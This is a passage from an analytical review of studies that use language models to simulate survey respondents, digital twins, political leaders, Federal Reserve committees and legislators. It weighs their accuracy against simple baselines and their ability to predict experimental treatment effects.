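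This would explain why THESEUS pulled partisans towards an even split but not Black voters, who are also politically fairly uniform, a result Verasight calls paradoxical. Race came directly from the census, so it was not subject to this kind of error. Verasight did not test this explanation. A direct test would give a model the same questions and personas in both answer formats, first with each person's real party and then with a predicted one.

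Other information in the prompt can also make simulated people's answers more alike. When Verasight added current news, the model treated reports of national opinion as instructions for how each simulated person should answer, and their views converged.

### What would "a Chinese official" say?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and results from elsewhere are generally worse. Earlier examples include the questions about values in 63 countries in Chen and colleagues' study and the nearly uniform Nigerian answers in Ziaei's.

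Even a study of several countries may reveal little about each one. Ma (2025), in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, simulated 6,076 people from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States who had taken part in a survey about facial recognition. The example persona includes the person's age, sex, income and education, and the fact that she does not belong to an ethnic minority "in your country", but never names the country. Ma also combines the results for all four countries, so readers cannot tell whether the models predicted Chinese opinion better or worse than American opinion.

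The language of the prompt may matter, because a question in Chinese may lead the model to draw more on text by Chinese authors. Wang and colleagues mention changing the language as a possible remedy but did not test it. But when the persona is an official, prompting in Chinese could replace a foreign stereotype with the government's public line, because official statements and state media make up much of what is published in Chinese about China's foreign policy.

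No study described here tested the persona "a Chinese official", but the findings on other groups suggest how a model would play it. Much of the English text that uses the phrase is by foreign journalists and analysts, so the model would probably give an outsider's picture of how Chinese officials think. Officials themselves mostly publish prepared statements. Neither source records how officials argue in private or when they give way. In a simulated blockade, the persona might refer to sovereignty and national humiliation in every answer, while a real official might be more worried about fuel stocks or a rival ministry.

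Expert reviewers may not notice the problem. The NATO attachés and specialists who recognised Russian practice in the Arctic game know far more about Russia than an ordinary reader, but they are still outsiders, so a good imitation of an outsider's view would seem right to them. Cheng and colleagues warn against judging simulations by how believable they are, partly because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience with.

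An analyst can at least check how much the persona's nationality changes the model's answers. She could run the blockade scenario with "an official", "a Chinese official" and "a French official", giving each the same orders and ships. If the answers differ mainly in rhetoric, the label has added little that would help predict a decision. She could also use Cheng and colleagues' exaggeration score, which needs no human answers, although a low score would not show that the persona was accurate. Their results suggest asking about a specific choice, such as whether to let a named tanker through, rather than asking for China's general view of the blockade.

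### What reduces caricature?

Replacing an identity label with a name sometimes helps. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names that are distinctive of a group in US census data, such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real group members, because online text is more often linked to an author's name than to an explicit statement of race. There were exceptions, and names helped less for White personas. Names also can't indicate that someone has impaired vision or works in a foreign ministry.

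Facts related to the question help more than demographics. Ma tested three models with demographic personas, with descriptions of each person's experiences and views of facial recognition, and with both. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.06 with demographics alone, from 0.25 to 0.42 with experiences and views alone, and from 0.37 to 0.45 with both. For GPT-4o, adding demographics to experiences and views improved the score by at most 0.02 on any question.

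Part of that gain comes from telling the model something close to the answer. The personas included whether the person found facial recognition useful and reliable, and the model then predicted whether that person accepted it. Someone has to ask people those questions first, so the method is better suited to extending an existing survey than to replacing one.

Longer profiles don't reliably help either. In its second study, Verasight added each person's voting history and view of Trump's tariffs, switched to a newer model, and told it to reason step by step. Predictions of congressional vote improved, those of Trump approval got worse, and those on immigration remained poor. Step-by-step reasoning did cut THESEUS's average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. But the instructions told the model to begin with the positions implied by the person's party and ideology, which would encourage stereotyping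 on any question where party doesn't determine people's views.

Digital twins based on interview transcripts are more promising. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes their early results as encouraging, with 85 percent relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. But a rich profile doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the digital twins in Smith's study estimated opinion poorly.

People who only want a wide range of ideas may not need demographic personas. Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine, for example, the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Personas with short invented biographies, including details such as a cat named George, usually produced a wider range of responses than personas based on race, gender or age. Some of that variety was superficial, because the models often repeated details from the biographies in their answers. Wang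 and colleagues did not compare these responses with people's, so the result supports using such personas for brainstorming but not for estimating how common a view is.

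## Can a model predict a particular person, leader or committee?

A language model can predict a particular person's answers fairly well if that person has already said a lot about related subjects. It does much worse on unfamiliar subjects and on choices that require the person to give something up, which is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a leader.

### Two tests of digital twins

Park and colleagues built digital twins from interviews. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life story and their views on social issues for about two hours, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The researchers then put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into a prompt and told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as that person.

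These twins matched 69.4 percent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, nine points more than demographic personas did. Adding each person's answers to other survey questions raised the figure to 72.8 percent, about seven points below the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The answer to about one question in ten appeared in the transcripts, and about four in ten could be inferred from them. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Shorter interviews might work almost as well, because twins built from a random fifth of each transcript matched 67.1 percent of answers.

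A conventional statistical method that used demographics and survey answers did about as well as the best twins, at 72.6 percent. However, it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The twins didn't need those answers, so a researcher could ask them a question nobody had asked before.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back people who had already spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In all, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and then answered the new questions as that person's twin.

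For each outcome, the researchers calculated accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person ÷ range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
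| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Giving the model hundreds of a person's own answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance, and by 0.014 over giving it no information about the person.

The correlation measures how well the twins distinguish people who give high answers from those who give low ones. The full twins did best, but their correlation of 0.197 means their answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

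Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off. A company could use such a ranking to find the customers most likely to buy, but an analyst could not use it to predict what one person will do.

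The twins also estimated averages poorly. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking eight to ten randomly chosen people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the twins' errors. One was that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, which they call insufficient individuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were 0.175 away from those the same model gave with no information about the person, and 0.252 away from the person's own. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

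The second distortion was stereotyping. The twins' answers differed by only 0.132 from those of personas built from demographics alone, so the model apparently gave little weight to most of the information it had about each individual.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The paper's term for this disparity is "representation bias".

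The twins' answers were also ideologically biased. They showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of their human counterparts.

Finally, the twins were too rational. They showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. One exception was the "default effect", people's tendency to stick with whichever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed this effect in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that their training data included descriptions of certain errors.

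*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The publisher's news release, posted on Scimex as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the twins as closer to generic personas than to the people they represent. The result also matters commercially, because Simile, a start-up based on the interview research, has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues.

### Why the two studies disagree

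Park and colleagues later checked their own twins for these distortions and found that several were absent. Demographic personas agreed with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the real person only 61 percent. Twins given interviews and survey answers were closer to the real person, agreeing with them 73 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 percent. These twins also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype.

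A better model could explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and none beat the correlation of 0.232 that GPT-4.1 reached at its most predictable setting. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse.

The content of the questions probably matters more. The interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, which the General Social Survey also asks about. Peng and colleagues gave their model mostly people's results from personality tests and reasoning problems, then asked it about subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and streaming services. Someone's score on a test of extraversion does little to help predict whether they will object to targeted advertising. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require building twins of the same people from both kinds of material.

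Even the interview twins predicted people's choices in economic games no better than simpler methods did. Participants played five games for real money, deciding for instance how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins chose too much like players trying to maximise their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

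### Predicting one answer from others

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested a method between a demographic persona and a full twin. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Three openly available models used a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions to predict that person's answers to 14 others. The models had no training on other respondents' answers.

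The best language model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3 percent for a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents. The paper emphasises that the model achieved about 90 percent of the random forest's accuracy. But the model's improvement over always choosing the most common answer was only 47 percent as large as the random forest's. The prompt also listed how the population had answered, so a model could have reached 46.6 percent without using any information about the individual.

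Results varied greatly by subject. On which party would best improve welfare, the models averaged 67 percent, about the same as the random forest. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, they averaged 23 percent, compared with 56 percent for the random forest. The paper suggests that safety training makes models hedge on this sensitive question. But hedging should push answers towards the middle of the scale, and two of the three models spread their answers more widely than people did. The models may instead have given too much weight to respondents' other opinions.

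*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that models given only demographics recovered almost nothing about individuals in the European Social Survey. Even for whole countries, an average of real survey answers from the same region predicted answers better than the simulation did.

### What a leader's words leave out

Modellers can't give a foreign president a two-hour interview and a questionnaire, so they have to use whatever record exists. The CIA has the best chance of assembling a good one. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, describes a tool that lets the agency's analysts talk to virtual versions of presidents and prime ministers. The tool supports teams who use secret intelligence and public information to profile leaders and predict their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani,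 then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it. None of the officials quoted said how often the virtual leaders had been right, and no accuracy figures appear to be public.

The agency may have tested the tool in secret. A convincing out-of-sample test would compare the chatbot's predictions with the analysts' own forecasts and with a simple rule, such as expecting the leader to do what he did last time. Until someone publishes such a test, the chatbot is evidence only that an intelligence agency finds simulated leaders useful, perhaps just as a quick way to search a profile.

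Modellers outside an intelligence agency must rely mainly on speeches, interviews and press conferences, which leaders use to influence people. A prime minister who has privately decided to accept a blockade may still threaten to break it, hoping to win a concession. Her staff may have written her speech, and she will probably avoid mentioning options that would embarrass her. The same phrase can also precede different decisions. A government that promises to "defend our sovereignty" might then send warships, file a protest or do nothing.

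A simulation can reproduce a leader's public words well and still be wrong about the leader's choices. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations of people from publicly available interviews and scores them on other interview answers by the same people, so it tests only what someone would say. A simulation that seems authentic may also be inaccurate. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) cites research in which people often found a model's impersonation of a public figure more authentic than the figure's real answers.

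### Turning speeches into a simulated rate committee

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate, offers a rare chance to compare what policymakers say in public with what they decide. Its nineteen participants, twelve of whom vote at any one time, speak often and on the record. The committee decides whether to raise, hold or cut the rate at eight scheduled meetings a year.

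Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built personas of seventeen of the nineteen. They collected 883 documents from 2006 to 2026, including speeches, testimony to Congress, press conferences and meeting transcripts. A language model condensed each opinion in these documents into one sentence, for example that inflation should stay near 2 percent. This produced 24,333 short passages. The number per person ranged from 83 for the newest regional president to 9,855 for the chair.

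When a researcher asks one of these personas a question, software turns the question into an embedding and finds the passages from that member with the most similar embeddings. It puts at most five of these passages in the prompt, along with a short biography, and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. This technique, called retrieval, leaves the language model unchanged, so the researchers can update a persona with a new speech as soon as it is public.

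The personas imitated the members' speech well. When the prompt included three passages, a classifier correctly identified which of the seventeen members a persona was imitating 48 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. A second classifier scored 0.23 at distinguishing the personas' sentences from real ones, on a scale from 0 (it can't tell them apart) to 1 (it always can). That is close to the 0.15 it scored on two sets of sentences by the same real member.

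But the personas were poor at predicting votes. Helm and Dassori asked them to raise, hold or cut the rate at each of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, and the simulated votes were correct for 17. Answering "hold" every time would have been correct for 15. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can capture how officials talk without being able to predict what they decide.

Helm and Dassori got better results by measuring the tone of the personas' answers and ignoring their votes. For each meeting, every persona received the current figures for inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, then answered 30 questions about monetary policy. Averaging the embeddings of a member's answers gives a list of numbers, ψᵢ. The researchers also averaged the embeddings of typical "hawkish" statements, which favour higher rates, and subtracted the average for "dovish" ones, which favour lower rates.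 The result, u, is an axis running from dovish to hawkish, and a member's position on it is

stanceᵢ = ψᵢ · u

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The committee's score for that meeting is its members' average stance. A simple classifier, fitted only to earlier meetings, then turned the score into a prediction.

This method was right about 22 of the 32 meetings, a reported accuracy of 0.69 against a base rate of 0.47. A classifier that used the economic figures without any personas was right about 16, so the simulated answers helped. But an index built from the chair's persona alone was also right about 22, so simulating the whole committee may not have been necessary.

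Always predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision would have been right at 25 meetings. This rule fails whenever the committee changes course, which it did seven times. The index correctly predicted two of those changes. Forecasters care most about the meetings where the decision changes, so the index has some value despite its lower score, although it missed all six cuts.

GPT-4o-mini's training data ends in late 2023. For meetings after that, the index did no better than always predicting "hold", so its earlier success might reflect memory of the outcomes. The data can't confirm this, because the committee only held or cut rates at those later meetings, and a method that never predicts a cut couldn't have beaten "hold" there anyway.

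The index may be more useful for showing the general direction of policy. Its rank correlation with the level of the interest rate rose from 0.42 for the rate at the time to 0.84 for the rate eight meetings later. Members' language may therefore turn hawkish or dovish well before rates reach the corresponding level. However, rates changed direction only a few times between 2018 and 2025, and this result is very uncertain.

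The Federal Reserve also publishes transcripts of its closed meetings after five years. When Helm and Dassori let the personas use these transcripts before their release dates, the score rose from 22 to 24. Members' private remarks may be more revealing than their public ones, but a gain of two meetings is too small to tell.

### A score of 93.75 percent

Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, report a much higher score for the same committee. They sorted past members into three types, such as the "Regional Pragmatist", and had GPT-4o play one of each type rather than named members. Another simulated participant, the Economist, drafted three policy options, which the three members debated and voted on.

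The best version of FedSight correctly predicted the committee's rate decision at 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024, or 93.75 percent. It got the direction right at all 16 but the size of one change wrong. Always predicting a hold would have been right at nine meetings, or 56.25 percent. Repeating the previous decision would have given the right direction at 12.

Hou and colleagues tested three versions of the system on the same 16 meetings. The best version was right at only one more meeting than the other two, which were each right at 14.

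The simulated members also had a lot of help from the probabilities implied by financial markets and the real members' published rate forecasts, which they received two days before each meeting. By then, traders have often worked out what the committee will do. The natural comparison is with a rule that picks the decision markets consider most likely, but Hou and colleagues compare FedSight mainly with other forecasting models. One of these, a linear regression, got the direction right only 31.25 percent of the time, well below the accuracy of always predicting "hold".

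The results could also easily be contaminated, because GPT-4o's training data runs to about October 2023 and so covers the first six meetings and all four rate rises. Hou and colleagues argue that their system relies more on reasoning about current data than on recall, but asking a model to reason doesn't prevent recall. FedSight's perfect score on the 2018 meetings is what recall would produce. The ten meetings after October 2023 are a fairer test. FedSight was right at nine or more of them, while a forecast of "hold" every time would have been right at seven.

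*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) set a harder task. It used 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the decision differed from both the previous and the next one. Seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, with views ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, read economic figures and a Federal Reserve report on regional conditions, then debated for up to ten rounds. They did not receive market probabilities.

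| Simulation | Meetings | Right direction | Always "hold" | Repeat last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm and Dassori, 2022–2025 | 32 | 22 | 15 | 25 |
| Hou and colleagues, 2023–2024 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Takano and colleagues, isolated decisions | 60 | 31 | 30 | 0 |

In the hardest of these tests, the simulated committee was right about one more meeting than a forecast that always predicted "hold". It never predicted a rise when the real committee cut, or a cut when the real committee raised. Votes to hold rose from 234 out of 420 before the debates to 296 afterwards, although Takano and colleagues say that debate reduced the models' bias towards holding. Even the strongly dovish member usually voted to hold after debate. Real committees also move towards agreement as they talk, but here the discussion removed some of the disagreement that the designers had built in.

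### Does party predict votes just as well?

Legislatures provide far more decisions than a rate committee. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 27,770 votes by 710 members of the European Parliament on 47 proposals in 2024. Each prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. It also included speeches about the proposal from each group, with names and parties removed. The main model's training ended before the first of these votes.

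About 77 percent of the real votes were in favour, 17 percent were against and 6 percent were abstentions. Simple accuracy would therefore reward a model that always voted in favour. Kreutner and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of predicted "for" votes that really were "for") with recall R (the share of real "for" votes that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

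Each simulation's score is the average of its F1 scores for the three types of vote, weighted by how common each type was. A model that always votes "for" has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 for that type, which gives an F1 of 0.87. It scores 0 on the other two types, so its weighted average is about 0.67. The best simulation scored 0.793.

Most of the benefit of the personas came from party affiliation. A smaller model scored 0.728 with the full persona and 0.681 with only a name, which was barely better than always predicting a vote in favour. Adding the national party to the name raised the score to 0.722. Age, gender, birthplace, country and European group together added another 0.006.

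A simple party rule would not necessarily have done as well as the simulation, because a forecaster applying one has to know in advance how each party will vote. The model inferred this from the speeches and its training data. The best model predicted the majority position of the European groups 86 percent of the time. It was less reliable for groups on the far left and far right, and it almost never predicted abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that real members often abstain when their national party and European group disagree, a conflict that has no consequences for a simulated politician.

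*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each persona included a biography, facts about the district, the bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. Simulated party leaders and committee chairs voted first, and the other personas saw the results before voting.

The simulation predicted about 92 percent of votes correctly. Five older statistical methods scored between 81 and 87 percent when trained on a fifth of the voting data. When trained on three fifths, the best of them reached 91.7 percent, about the same as the simulation. So the language model's advantage is that it needs few past votes, which would help most with newly elected members.

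Li and colleagues give no baseline for party-line voting, so the 92 percent accuracy is hard to judge. House members rarely break with their party, so a rule that assigned each member their party's position might be nearly as accurate. The simulated leaders' votes gave the personas a good indication of that position. When the researchers removed the step in which leaders voted first, accuracy fell to 80.7 percent.

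The researchers checked whether the model was relying on memory of particular politicians. Replacing members' names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy only from 91.8 to 90.8 percent. Giving members the names of colleagues with opposing views lowered it to 90.1 percent. The model evidently relied mainly on the profiles, although it could still have recognised a famous bill from its contents and remembered how the parties voted.

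*PoliticalSim*, a newer simulation by Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), models the legislative process in more detail but provides less evidence about real politicians. They argue that earlier work oversimplified the process, and they add committees, budget negotiations and interest groups. Their 100 bills are fictional, and a formula determines how much each legislator gains from a bill. For legislators elected by district, the formula gives local interests a weight of 0.7 and the party's position a weight of 0.3. The simulation can show whether models behave as political theories predict, but not whether they can predict how a particular legislator would vote.

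### Which decision-makers can a model predict?

A long record helps when it includes decisions like the one in question. Removing 20 past votes from each House member's profile cut accuracy from 91.8 to 83.4 percent. Adding more material is less useful. When Li and colleagues gave the model every available past vote instead of a sample of 20, its predictions got worse as the record grew. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked just as well. An analyst who has three comparable decisions and a thousand speeches by a foreign leader should therefore probably give the model the three decisions and only the most relevant speeches.

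Repeated decisions also help, because researchers can measure how often a simulation is right. But a committee that meets eight times a year and usually repeats its last decision is easy to predict without a language model. To be useful, the simulation has to predict when the committee will change course, and there are few such changes to test it on.

Having few options makes a correct prediction more likely, even by luck, but it doesn't help much with predicting the less common options. Helm and Dassori's index missed all six interest rate cuts, Takano and colleagues' committee missed 11 of 15, and the simulated European Parliament hardly ever abstained. FedSight is the exception, and it had market probabilities as input.

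The cabinet facing a naval blockade meets none of these conditions. It may never have dealt with a blockade before, it can combine dozens of possible measures, and its ministers' public statements are partly meant to mislead the other side. If it has negotiated in every past dispute, a model will probably predict that it will negotiate again, as would anyone who had read the same history. The analyst needs to know whether the cabinet will act differently this time, and the rate committee studies suggest that simulations are weakest at predicting such departures from past behavior.

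## Can simulations predict what changes people's decisions?

Suppose 40 percent of people support fuel rationing, and 48 percent support it if farmers are exempt. A simulation estimates 55 and 63 percent. Both estimates are 15 points too high, but the difference between them exactly matches the exemption's treatment effect, which is the 8-point increase in support it causes.

The errors cancel only if they are the same for both versions, and a wrong baseline can make them differ. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) recreated an experiment in which groups of five shared facts before making a decision. When a chatbot guided the discussion, human groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 relevant facts. Groups simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned 27.2 facts without guidance, so guidance could add at most 2.8, and it added 1.0.

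### Matching the population and matching the response

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, define the human and simulated treatment effects as

τ(H) = average over P of [Y(1, H) − Y(0, H)]

τ(L) = average over Q of [Y(1, L) − Y(0, L)]

Y(1, H) is the answer a person would give with the treatment, such as the exemption for farmers, and Y(0, H) is the same person's answer without it. L marks the answers a language model gives in that person's place. P is the human population and Q is the set of personas.

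The two effects can differ because the personas don't resemble the population. A simulation with too many farmers would overstate the effect of the exemption even if each simulated farmer reacted as a real one would, but an analyst can correct this by giving the farmers less weight. The effects can also differ because the model reacts differently from the people it represents. The personas could match the census while the simulated farmers ignored an exemption that would sway real ones, and an analyst could detect this error only by comparing the simulated answers with human answers to the same question.

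Zhu and colleagues suggest that simulations may match people's reactions to a treatment more easily than they match populations, because the prompt contains the whole treatment but only a small part of what makes a person individual. They compare simulated respondents to online workers, who are not typical of the public but often respond to experimental treatments much as the public does. However, online workers are people, so their similarity to the public shows that an unrepresentative human sample can give the right effect, but is little evidence about whether a language model will react as a person would.

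### Seventy survey experiments

The most favourable evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated in 2024 and *Nature* published in 2026. The study covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a varied sample of Americans in each condition, then compared its average answers across conditions.

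The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the 156 effects that the original experimenters had made hypotheses about and found a correlation of 0.81 between predicted and real effects. Correlations also remained high for experiments that were not published or online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the results can't explain the success. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, cautioned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding their behaviour.

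GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects, which it systematically overestimated. Suppose a message raises support by 4 points and the model predicts 8. The prediction has the right direction but is off by 4 points, as a prediction of no effect would be. In Shao and colleagues' reanalysis, GPT-4's average squared error was only 10 percent lower than that of always predicting zero. Rescaling its predictions using the relationship between predicted and real effects in the other experiments raised the improvement to 66 percent. The predictions evidently contained useful information about which effects were larger, but putting them on the right scale required human results.

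Other studies also found that models predicted the direction of effects better than their size. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in *Can AI replace human subjects?* and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects, but only 47 percent of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. When the original studies had found no significant effect, the GPT-4 simulations produced one 71.6 percent of the time. A model that produces effects this often will reproduce many real ones, but its positive results are weak evidence that a treatment works.

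In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest Qwen model reproduced seven of nine experiments on business operations, while the smallest failed on six. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced several effects on how accurate people thought information was. The size of the effects and the conditions that strengthened them varied between models.

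### When "no effect" is a good guess

Many treatments in social science do very little, so a simulation can score well by predicting that nothing will change. Shao and colleagues checked how much of GPT-4's success was of this kind. They used an equivalence test, which a simulation passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap between its effect and the human one lies within a chosen margin, ±δ. A forecast of zero passes whenever

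|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

where b is the measured human effect and SE is its standard error. If people's answers move by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, the left side is 0.116. Zero therefore passes with a margin of 0.20, before anyone has run a simulation.

With that margin, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 effects, but a forecast of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. A simulation with GPT-4's random variation but no reaction to the treatments would average 61 passes, so GPT-4's total is almost no evidence in its favour. The evidence that GPT-4 reacted to the treatments comes from the other 16 passes, where zero failed. The unresponsive simulation would average only 1.6 of those.

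Shao and colleagues found the same problem when they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a climate experiment with 4,003 Americans. Some participants read that 79 percent of Americans think their fellow Americans should try to fight global warming. Reading this barely changed participants' intentions to speak up about the issue, which rose by 0.007 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulation showed a rise of 0.028. Sonnet passed the equivalence test, but so did two smaller models that predicted a slight fall.

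The message did change what people believed about other Americans' views, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet predicted a change of only 0.065. GPT-4's predicted effects had usually been too large, so shrinking Sonnet's prediction by a factor learned from GPT-4 would have made it less accurate.

### More realistic answers, less accurate effects

Analysts often choose the prompt that best reproduces people's existing answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether that prompt also best predicts treatment effects. They used a climate experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries received one of eleven treatments or none. Three small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, answered as each participant.

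The models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, with errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their errors on treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between error on answers and error on effects was only 0.10.

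Showing the models answers from six similar participants gave the lowest error in predicting individual answers, but it raised the error in predicting experimental effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Prompting the models to reason from a person's values to their behaviour lowered the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently make individual answers more realistic. An analyst with no experimental results to check against would probably have judged the prompts by their individual answers and chosen the one that predicted effects less accurately.

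Actions were particularly hard to predict. Besides asking about beliefs and policies, the experiment let participants do work that would plant up to eight trees. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing the work was 0.11 among people but 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, so the model's simulated actions matched its stated beliefs more closely than people's actions matched theirs. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in a treatment, the model's predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. A simulation could therefore correctly predict that a message will make people more worried about fuel shortages but be wrong about whether they will drive less.

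Training models on past experiments may improve their predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found that training on individual participants' responses improved simulations of studies left out of the training data. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) used specially trained models to add simulated participants to behavioural trials, but found no detectable gain in its main test, in Ghana. The simulated effects largely copied the differences between groups in the pilot data. If a small pilot overstates an effect by chance, simulated participants that copy it will make the mistake look better supported. GPT-4o reproduced the published result of a Swedish trial, but the published paper might have been in its training data. The study recommends registering predictions before a trial begins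 and using models whose training data are known.

### Three foreign-policy experiments

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test on foreign-policy decisions. They recreated three experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022, each about a bias that can make decision-makers more hawkish.

One experiment tested loss framing. Participants chose between a policy that would certainly save 200 of 600 people in an epidemic and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Some read the outcomes described as lives saved, and others read the same outcomes described as lives lost. In another experiment, participants judged whether an adversary had deliberately caused an unexplained sinking. Some were told that people had died, and others that no one had. In the last, participants rated a trade proposal after being told who had written it, to test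 whether they would value the same terms less if they came from China, the adversary.

In the human study, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups discussed the problem as equals, and 365 groups had a leader who heard from advisers and then decided. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas built from participants' survey answers, with a short narrative about each person. In the simulated groups, each member was a separate copy of the model that read a shared chat, chose whether to speak, and then gave a private answer. The group's decision was the median answer in groups of equals and the leader's answer in groups with a leader.

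Zhu and colleagues classified each effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant, and compared the human and simulated classifications:

| Experiment | Individuals | Groups of equals | Leaders with advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss framing | Match: more risk-taking | Match: more risk-taking | Match: more risk-taking |
| Hostile intent | Match: deaths increase suspicion | Effect among people only | Match |
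| Adversary's proposal | Match: no significant effect | Match | Effect in simulation only |

The classifications matched in all three cases for individuals and in four of six for groups. Five of the six group effects had the same sign in the simulations as in humans. The exception was the adversary's proposal in groups with leaders, where simulated leaders showed a significant effect and the human effect was small, non-significant and in the opposite direction.

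The perfect individual score is partly due to how the prompt was chosen. Zhu and colleagues compared four prompts on these experiments and selected this one partly because it matched all three classifications, while the others matched one or two. The group results are a somewhat fairer test, but flipping a coin for each sign would get at least five of six right about 11 percent of the time. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of the answers, since the epidemic problem is among the most famous in psychology and Kertzer and colleagues published their results before the model's training data ended. The simulations could also get the sign of an effect right but its size wrong, as the human and simulated effects differed significantly in three of the six group comparisons.

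Deaths in the sinking scenario made human groups of equals more suspicious, but GPT-4o's simulated groups gave them little weight. The transcripts help explain why. The scenario included the phrase "without further information", and the simulated group members repeatedly treated it as a reason not to judge, talking about gathering intelligence instead. An analyst simulating a blockade could easily suppress the reaction she wants to study by adding a similar caveat. She can check for this by removing the caveat and seeing whether the effect changes.

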